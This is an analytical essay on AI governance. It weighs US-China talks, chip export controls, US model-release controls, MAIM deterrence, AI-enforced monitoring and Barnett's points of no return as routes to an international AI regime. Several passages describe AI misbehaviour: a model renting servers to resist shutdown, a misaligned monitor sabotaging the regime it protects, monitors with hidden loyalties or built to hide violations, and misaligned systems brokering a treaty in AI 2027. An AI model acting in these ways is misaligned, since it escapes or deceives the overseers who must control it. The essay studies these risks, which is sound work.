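Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be a shared norm about conduct, which goes a little further than a dialogue.

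This account comes from the American side, and the norm's scope is unclear. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second wording would leave out most of what a drone does. The norm would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

The agreement probably requires little of either side. Few leaders want a machine to start a war without them, so most would have reason to keep humans involved even if their rival didn't. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the two leaders can state a common interest, but little evidence that they would give up something they wanted. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against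 "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was using a harm from AI as an argument for racing, as states would in a divisive crisis.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Washington already banned sales of the most advanced US AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need extra licences because the chips could end up in China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

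These restrictions are binding and took effect immediately, unlike anything the two countries had agreed to. But they are American law aimed at a rival, and China has not accepted them as legitimate, so they don't form a regime between the two. They are the kind of restrictions a country might impose when it is ahead and wants to stay ahead. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, and a government that believes this has less reason to accept an equal deal.

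The rule could still be useful to a later regime. Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on AI training would need to know who is using which chips, and American officials are now collecting some of that information abroad. China would probably trust this information only if it could check the records too.

Chip controls and diplomacy also interfere with each other. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the United States was already treating chip access as something to bargain with, at least informally. It could offer to relax the controls in exchange for verified limits, although the offer will be worth less as China learns to make its own chips.

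### Rules for weapons and a proposed ban

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, they had discussed the subject for thirteen years and gave experts two more years to write a text, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process that ended in a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposed binding rules.

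This is a weak step for now, though it could lead to a strong regime for one kind of weapon. The war in Ukraine shows how hard that would be. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasters expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. By one account that Dasdan cites, about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio link or the target is out of range. A drone that finds its own way to the target avoids the jamming, so each side gains from giving its drones more autonomy. Ukraine's policy still requires a human to make the final decision. But states at war may prefer an arms race to mutual limits if they think the limits would help the enemy, and then they have no shared interest for a treaty to protect.

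Rules on autonomous weapons would also not address the main danger, because a laboratory could train a superintelligence without building any weapons. The Geneva talks are mostly a test of whether the major powers will accept any binding rules on military AI, and so far two of the most important of them are reluctant.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

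Such a law would be strict, but it would not be an international regime. It would put the United States in the second table's position of holding back alone. China might then race, or it might take the law as proof that the United States would keep a deal. A public law with penalties for American companies would be more convincing than a president's promise, though a later Congress could repeal it. The bill shows that some American politicians want limits as strict as those in Scher and colleagues' draft, but the administration's policy of protecting the American lead is a much better guide to what Washington would accept now.

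### How far these steps change the odds

The record of arms control suggested a starting guess of about 10% for a strong and lasting AI regime. Suppose that rivals hold talks like those of 2026 in 90% of the worlds that later build such a regime, and in 60% of the worlds that never build one. Seeing the talks then raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%. The increase is small because talks are easy to hold, and states that don't intend to limit themselves often hold them too. The new chip controls may cancel some of this increase.

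This has a modest effect on the conditional claim. If humanity survives in 70% of worlds with a strong regime and 10% of worlds without one, raising the chance of a regime from 10% to 14% raises the share of surviving worlds that have one from 44% to 53%. The talks provide almost no evidence on whether humanity could survive without a regime, which is what most of the disagreement about the claim concerns.

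Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Another promise to talk about AI would hardly change these estimates. An agreement to report large training runs to each other, or to let each other inspect even one data centre, would change them much more, because a government that intended to develop AI without limits would have good reason to refuse it.

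## Safety without agreement between states

Humanity might survive even if the United States and China never agree on more than talks. One country could keep all dangerous AI under its own control, rivals could frighten each other into holding back, or an AI system could enforce limits everywhere. Scher and Thiergart set no deadline for their prediction, so one of these arrangements would refute it only if it kept working indefinitely without turning into a regime.

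### Control by one country

Scher and Thiergart concede that an American lead might make cooperation unnecessary for a time. This assumes that rivals lack the chips to build dangerous AI themselves, that they can't steal it, and that the American government restrains its own companies.

At the start of 2026, the US government seemed unlikely to restrain AI developers. The Trump administration had entered office promising to get government out of the AI industry's way (Axios, *AI+ Government*). In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. This announcement led to the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

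Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

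Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreigners from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but said this had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

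The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at first. The company said this shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*). On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

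Commentators disagree about whether these steps amount to licensing. An article in Just Security, published before the directive, argued that the order created no licences and couldn't lawfully have done so without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. The Center for American Progress thinks they do, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic and will treat a request as mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agrees that the result is involuntary approval in practice.

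These views are compatible. The order created no licence, but the government found an existing law that let it withdraw a model. It is less clear that export control law could support routine approval of every new model, including for American users.

Other countries also can't easily tell what the American rules are. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A regime depends on shared expectations, and secret rules can hardly create those abroad.

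The United States therefore moved a long way in 2026 towards controlling who may use its best models, but much less towards controlling their development. As far as the public text shows, a company could still train a more dangerous model and use it internally, and AI that automates its own research would probably start inside a company in this way. The test that decides which models are covered also measures only hacking ability.

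The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that once a model's weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The US government couldn't have withdrawn a Chinese open model that people had already downloaded.

### How long a lead could last

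Estimates so far put the leading Chinese developers and the best open models between a few months and half a year behind. Export controls might lengthen this lead, but better algorithms weaken their effect by reducing the computing power a system needs. Suppose the controls limit China to a tenth of the computing power it would now need to build some dangerous system. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, China will have enough in about two years. If the controls limit it to a hundredth, it will have enough in about four years, or in little more than one year at the fastest rate in Barnett's range. This assumes that China keeps up with the algorithms but never gets more chips, and it will probably get some.

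Theft could end the lead sooner. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs, but not the intelligence service of a major power.

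A short lead also limits how careful the leader can be. RANE warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. If the United States is six months ahead and its rivals don't slow down, it can spend at most six months in total on extra safety work before they catch up. Controls on release alone use up less of the lead because development can continue, but they also give less protection.

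American control alone would therefore probably only delay the need for an agreement. It would refute the conditional claim only if other countries remained permanently unable to build dangerous AI.

A partnership between the United States and its allies could also grow into an international regime. Belfield proposes that they and private companies jointly carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. Participants would get access to advanced chips in return. The partnership would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Allies would then have a say in the rules, which they didn't have in June, when their citizens lost access to two models overnight.

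### Threats between rivals

In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence named "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They reasoned that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so the others would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from seeking sole control.

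Sabotage could start with spies spoiling a training run and escalate through cyberattacks to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could already do this, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a few well-chosen disruptions could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

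The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters with a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

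V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With invented values of π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If retaliation would do twice as much damage, the threshold rises to 2,020. The threat of a more destructive nuclear war therefore makes both sides safer.

In the same paper's model of a race to build human-level AI, the damage a catastrophe would cause doesn't affect a country's decision to race. Waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, because the country's rival goes ahead anyway. This assumption is bleaker than the one in the assurance game above, where a race between two countries was riskier than one country racing alone. MAIM is meant to change this by giving a country that holds back a way to stop its rival too.

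### Seeing the other side's projects

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project in time only if it knows what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would mostly watch chips and data centres, and could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, spread over many laboratories. Spying on a project to see how close it is to superintelligence also looks much like spying to steal its technology, so the monitoring could provoke a crisis.

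Even good intelligence could mislead a government. Suppose that one in 50 of a rival's large AI projects is a real attempt to build superintelligence, and that spies classify 90% of projects correctly. Of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 real attempts and 98 of the 980 harmless projects. About 84% of the flagged projects would be harmless, and two real attempts would go undetected. A government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones, such as chatbots and cloud services, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first, knowing that the other might strike on a false alarm.

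Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They would reduce the danger with inspections and other transparency measures, which a country could demand under threat of sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it can't see the activity until the threat has worked. It could threaten other targets instead, such as harmless data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but states tend to resist such blackmail.

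### Where the red line is

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies will also approach the line gradually, handing over a little more research to AI each month, and no single step will look like a reason to attack. Drawing the line earlier, at a certain level of ability, is hard because a new model's abilities are difficult to predict.

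Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice if it failed. But although AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably by late 2026, it is hard to name a day when this became alarming. China's main public response that year was to agree to a dialogue. Its government either didn't think anyone was close to a dangerous threshold or wasn't sure where that threshold was.

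### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage may only slow a project down. A developer can restart a failed training run from the last good copy of the model, MIRI notes, and even the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI analysis draws on, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

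Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at RAND on a related problem. If the penalty for racing is losing the project, a country that gives up its project voluntarily is no better off than one that tries and gets caught. Say that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and the chance of getting past the saboteurs is 20%. Trying has an expected value of 20 minus 10, or 10, so the government tries. To deter it, rivals must either push its chance of success below 10% or threaten a further punishment for getting caught that is worth more than 12.5.

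That further punishment creates the risk of war. An attack on a data centre could start a war that neither side wants. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide that letting the United States win was safer than carrying out its threat. If companies made their projects resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

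Hendrycks and Khoja respond that countries will be tempted to attack each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. An agreed series of escalating steps would at least let them signal displeasure before they used missiles. They add that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful, because a country that has to guard against sabotage will have less to spend on research. These are reasonable grounds for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race. They don't show that MAIM would keep humanity safe for long, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't say that it would. They hope it will hold "for some years" until states can move to something they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* likewise finds it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently. As algorithms improve, dangerous projects will also need fewer chips, which will make them smaller and less obvious targets.

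### From threats to rules

MAIM could still refute the conditional claim if it lasted without any agreed rules. But the critics find MAIM least stable when it has no rules, and nearly every proposal for making it safer adds an element of a regime.

The simplest proposals are that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and keep a communication line open during a crisis. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could serve this purpose. If such exchanges produced stable expectations about what each side may do, they would form a weak regime.

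Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". If Washington and Beijing both knew that neither was allowed to run fully automated AI research, let each other check, and agreed on what would happen to a violator, they would have a strong regime even without a signed treaty. Scher and Thiergart's Story 2 follows this path, with China's threat of war leading to an agreement that Chinese inspectors verify.

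MIRI would like the threats to apply much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or to large concentrations of them, because other countries can monitor these more easily than research. The resulting limits would resemble those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and would delay some of AI's benefits. Other strategists want to rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

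Deterrence is therefore more likely to lead to a regime than to replace one permanently. This is uncertain, though, because the early Cold War suggests that, with luck, states could rely on deterrence without a regime for longer than its critics expect.

### Enforcement by an AI system

AI could make a temporary lead permanent. In Story 3, a superhuman system that its developers have aligned sets up worldwide monitoring. Scher and Thiergart don't describe how this would work, but other parts of their report suggest some components. The system could track advanced chips from the factory onwards and check what each data centre was running without revealing the owner's secrets. Developers could also build other AI models to refuse to help anyone violate the rules. Scher and Thiergart think this last measure is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but may be extremely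 difficult for more capable ones.

When the system found a violation, it could act as a very good inspector and report it to governments, which would decide what to do. Or it could act more like a police force and respond on its own, for instance by disabling the chips.

The system has to be aligned. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might sabotage the regime it was supposed to protect. Using many copies of one system wouldn't help much. If one monitor misses 10% of violations because of a flaw in its training, a hundred copies with the same flaw will miss the same 10%. If two teams separately built monitors that each missed 10%, the pair would miss only 1%, as long as their flaws were unrelated.

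The system would also need years to set up the monitoring, and in that time another developer might build a second superhuman system. Scher and Thiergart point out that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips, in which case monitoring existing factories would no longer be enough.

### Who would instruct it

In Story 3 an American company builds the system but probably wouldn't decide alone what to do with it. If the US government could get Anthropic to switch off two commercial models on the day it asked, it would surely try to take charge of a system that could police the world. The system might then be aligned with what Washington wanted but not with what anyone else wanted.

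Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A promise to use it only for monitoring would be no easier to believe. Rivals might see the launch of such a system as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and try to sabotage it. The United States could therefore impose the monitoring only if it was so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and it would then be ruling other countries and using AI to enforce that rule.

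Some countries might accept it anyway. In Story 3, the system also protects democratic access to advanced AI, so a country that accepted monitoring could get medicines, technology and economic growth in return. A government that expected to lose the race might prefer this to fighting. If it came to see the limits as binding rules for both itself and the United States, the arrangement would be an imposed regime.

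The system would be most clearly international if governments set it up together. They would have to agree on what it looks for, who receives its reports and who may change it. They would also need to know that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. Scher and Thiergart discuss AI systems and data centres that both sides trust, but say these depend on technology developing favourably and on starting the work early.

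Each country could instead build its own monitor and send it to the other's data centres. This would remove the need to trust a shared system, but the countries would still have to decide what to do when the monitors disagreed. If both monitors had to report a violation before anyone acted, either country could protect its own projects by designing its monitor not to report them. If one report was enough, either country could use a false alarm as an excuse to attack.

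### Whether AI enforcement would last

A monitoring system that could improve and repair itself might outlast the government that launched it. This makes it the most plausible counterexample to the claim that an international regime is inevitable if humanity survives powerful AI. It gets harder to control AI through chips and secrecy as knowledge spreads, and harder to deter projects with threats as they get smaller, but a superhuman monitoring system could keep adapting to both changes.

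But it would be a counterexample only under narrow conditions. People would have to keep control of the system, since losing control would be a catastrophe. The country in charge would have to keep its advantage without using it to set up a lasting tyranny. And other states would have to keep obeying for generations because they had no choice, and never come to see the limits as legitimate. This last condition is unlikely on Young's view of regimes, though Krasner's stricter definition leaves more room for it.

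Scher and Thiergart seem to assume that the system's owners will seek political support. Human engineers would need that support to install equipment in other countries. A superhuman system might manage without it, for instance by breaking into foreign data centres and watching in secret. Story 3 doesn't rule this out, so the prediction of an international regime depends on what the owners choose to do.

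### Which cases count against the claim

Only the strong reading of the claim requires verified limits. The dialogue between the United States and China arguably satisfies the weak reading already, so the table shows what each case would imply if existing arrangements like it had lapsed. The table also assumes that humanity survives for a very long time, except where noted.

| Case | Weak reading | Strong reading |
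|---|---|---|
| An American lead that lasts only a few years | No test, because the claim has no deadline | No test |
| Permanent American dominance, with other countries unable to compete | Counts against | Counts against |
| American-led limits that other states accept as rules | Supports | Supports, if states verify and enforce the limits |
| Mutual threats without any agreed rules | Counts against | Counts against |
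| Mutual threats with agreed red lines and a crisis channel, but no inspections | Supports | Counts against |
| Mutual threats that enforce verified limits | Supports | Supports |
| AI monitoring that one country imposes and others never accept | Counts against | Counts against |
| AI monitoring that states set up together and can change | Supports | Supports |
| AI monitoring that nobody can correct or switch off | No test, because humanity has lost control | No test |

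## How the chance of a regime could be lost

Few governments want to halt AI development today. They could later decide that going further is unacceptably dangerous, but by then they may be unable to set up a regime with strong enough limits. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examines how they could lose this ability.

The limits Barnett has in mind follow MIRI's draft agreement, which would cap training, monitor data centres, restrict research and require inspections. Equipment in the data centres would check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training, and chip factories would supply only those data centres. People could still use existing AI models, which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous.

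Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Even an obedient model would count if it were very good at AI research. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace suggests that the best models of late 2026 may be close to meeting this definition, and if they already meet it, part of the window has closed.

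### What governments could and couldn't reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Monitoring equipment becomes untrustworthy | Existing chips, or new chip production, become too dispersed to track | – |
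| Training limits | – | Developers learn to train across many sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; it runs without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | – |

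The hardware is still fairly easy to track because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. But chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile them, and armies may refuse to open their data centres to inspectors.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the deal imagined in *AI 2040*, is more hopeful. Under the deal, the United States and China would move their chips to licensed sites where each could send auditors. This would rely on monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready. The United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

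Whether 98.5% is enough depends on how many chips are in the remaining 1.5%. If China had a million chips, 15,000 would be missing. Training a model on those would take nearly seven times as long as on 100,000 chips, which might give inspectors time to notice. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in less than two years the missing chips could train an equivalent model as quickly as 100,000 chips could at the start. Barnett's plan therefore needs limits on research as well as on chips.

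Limits on research might work for a while, because few people can advance the frontier and a government that recruited them for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence. The limits would work much less well once AI systems could do the research.

States have fallback options for the failures that Barnett calls reversible. If they stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, for instance, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. They would lose the benefits of using AI, so they would need to be very worried to agree to this.

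The main obstacle to a strong regime today is probably that leaders refuse inspections. They can change their minds, but the development of better algorithms and dangerous models can't be reversed. The political obstacles might therefore not clear until the technical ones have become permanent. A war between the United States and China would be especially bad, because it would end negotiations and give both sides a stronger reason to develop military AI.

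Barnett gives no probabilities, and the ratings are one researcher's judgements. The points of no return are also unclear, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to measure whether a model could set off runaway AI research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty is a reason not to declare that it is too late for a regime.

### Why use is harder to restrict than training

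Running an AI model takes far fewer chips than training it. To stop a dangerous model from being trained, inspectors have to watch the few places with enough chips for the several months of work that training takes. Once the model exists, preventing its use means watching every place with enough chips to run it, for as long as a copy might exist. Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, or allow only approved models to run.

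Even a government that deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to its rivals, because developers hold copies of the weights on many chips during ordinary training and save more along the way. Inspectors can count missile silos and watch workers destroy them, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a file is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading. Once thousands of people had downloaded them, that would be nearly impossible. A model that could rent its own servers and resist attempts to shut it down would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even these might fail.

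This is a problem for Scher and Thiergart's Story 1, in which governments delete every copy of an escaped AI system and then agree to limit training. Neither the United States nor China could prove to the other that it had kept no copy for study. A limit on training would not stop either country from using any copy it had kept, so the accident that finally led both governments to act would also leave them having to monitor use, which is much harder.

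The closing window Barnett describes is therefore mostly the chance to create a regime that monitors a limited number of large sites and leaves everyone else alone.

### Inspectors against superhuman AI

Even a regime that governments set up in time might not keep working. Scher and Thiergart think that verification designed for today's world would probably fail in a world with superintelligent AI, and that trying now to design verification that could withstand it is "likely futile". To illustrate, they cite RAND's description of the strongest attackers a data centre might face today: a state operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. In a world with human-level AI, they write, a similar operation might have 100,000 AI systems working at or above the level of human experts.

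Attackers are already getting stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

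AI can help inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart expect that automated researchers could improve tests of what a model can do, and that inspectors could update some of their methods as AI advanced. The signatories of an open letter described in The Philadelphia Inquirer expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, but also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Inspectors have a disadvantage in hardware, though, because they can update software overnight but need years to replace monitoring devices built into chips.

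Cryptography is a good test of this balance, because monitoring devices would rely on it to prove that their reports were genuine without revealing the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that advanced AI might break even trusted cryptographic methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, though neither affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

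The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing its unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

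Two days earlier Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses, and said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

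These discoveries partly support Scher and Thiergart's warning. AI found flaws in methods that experts had trusted, but a replacement already existed, and the companies found the flaws early enough to warn the American government. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Since nobody has published the details, outsiders can't tell whether any proposed monitoring device would have been vulnerable.

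The secrecy could also hurt an AI agreement. The US government knows which algorithms are weak and told the British government through classified channels. If American officials now offered China a monitoring device, Chinese engineers would have good reason to ask whether the Americans knew how to forge its reports. Both sides have to trust the cryptography, which is difficult if one may have better AI for breaking it.

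The balance between inspectors and violators also depends on when the regime begins. A regime that stopped AI development soon would mostly face violators with today's AI, and inspectors could use the same AI against them. A regime that began after someone had built superhuman AI would have to withstand that AI from its first day, perhaps with monitoring devices designed years earlier.

### What a closed window would do to the claim

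None of this refutes the conditional claim, because a claim about worlds that survive can be true even if hardly any do. Suppose each year a world has a 4% chance of setting up a regime that ends the danger, a 5% chance of losing the ability to build one, and a 1% chance of catastrophe. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 400 get a regime in time, 100 suffer a catastrophe first, and 500 lose the ability to build a regime.

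If the danger persists, all of those 500 worlds eventually suffer a catastrophe too. Every surviving world then has a regime, so the conditional claim is true, even though 600 of the 1,000 worlds are lost. If the window closed three times as fast, at 15% a year, only 200 worlds would get a regime and survive, but the claim would still be true. Barnett's analysis is therefore a poor reason to expect a regime, even for someone who accepts that survivors will have one.

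The claim fails if enough worlds survive after losing the chance of a regime. Suppose the danger fades in time in half of the 500 worlds, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easy or defences improve faster than attacks. Then 650 worlds survive, but only 62% of them have a regime. The claim is false in this case, even though humanity's prospects are better.

A government that notices it is losing the ability to build a regime doesn't know whether the danger will persist or fade. The loss is fatal if the danger persists, but may not matter much if it fades. Giving up on a regime because humanity might survive anyway would be a gamble that the danger will fade.

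### Regimes that would themselves be catastrophes

A regime could also arrive in time and stop dangerous AI, but ruin the future in another way. The worst political version is a totalitarian world government, which would try to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (passage reprinted by Econlib, 2008).

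Past totalitarian governments were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Econlib (2005) excerpts an earlier draft of the chapter, in which Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent or accidental. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he saw several ways a future totalitarian government might last. The subjects of a world government would have no freer and richer neighbours to compare it with. Better surveillance could stop opponents from organising, and longer lives for leaders would delay the deaths that had often brought change.

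Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for setting up a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under such a government would have nowhere else to go.

Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.005% a year, or one two-hundredth of the 1% yearly AI risk used earlier as an illustration. Anyone who thinks the AI risk is anywhere near 1% could accept a considerable increase in the risk of tyranny to remove it. But Caplan's figure includes futures in which the world never unites, so the risk under a world government should be higher. He also gave little weight to the threats that a world government might reduce. He was writing in 2008, when AI could do very little, and of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war made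 him hesitate.

His argument applies much less to an agreement between sovereign states. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, they would remain rivals, and people could still compare them and perhaps move from one to the other. The danger grows if a regime starts late and has to monitor small computers as well as large ones, since the police could use the same monitoring against political opponents. An early regime is safer because it needs less surveillance and has a better chance of stopping dangerous AI.

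AI could make any institution, good or bad, last much longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values almost perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. Human governments change because their leaders die and the successors want something else. An AI system could store its goals digitally, correct errors in the copies, and compare each successor with the original before giving it power. If the system controlled the world, there would also be no outside enemy to overthrow it.

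Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this is feasible, which doesn't make it likely, and their argument assumes that somebody can align AI with the institution's goals. Thorstad's demand that risk stay near zero for centuries is also hard to satisfy safely. People can repeal a regime that they are free to change, and in one tabletop exercise that Kokotajlo recalls, a new administration did so with fatal results. A regime that nobody could change would prevent such a repeal, but any error in its original rules would last as long as the regime did.

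### A treaty between misaligned systems

The third bad kind of regime looks like a diplomatic success. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is misaligned, and China does much the same with its own. By 2029 both countries have large AI-built arsenals, and they make peace in negotiations that their AI systems help conduct. The agreement relies on a new AI system, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will keep the peace.

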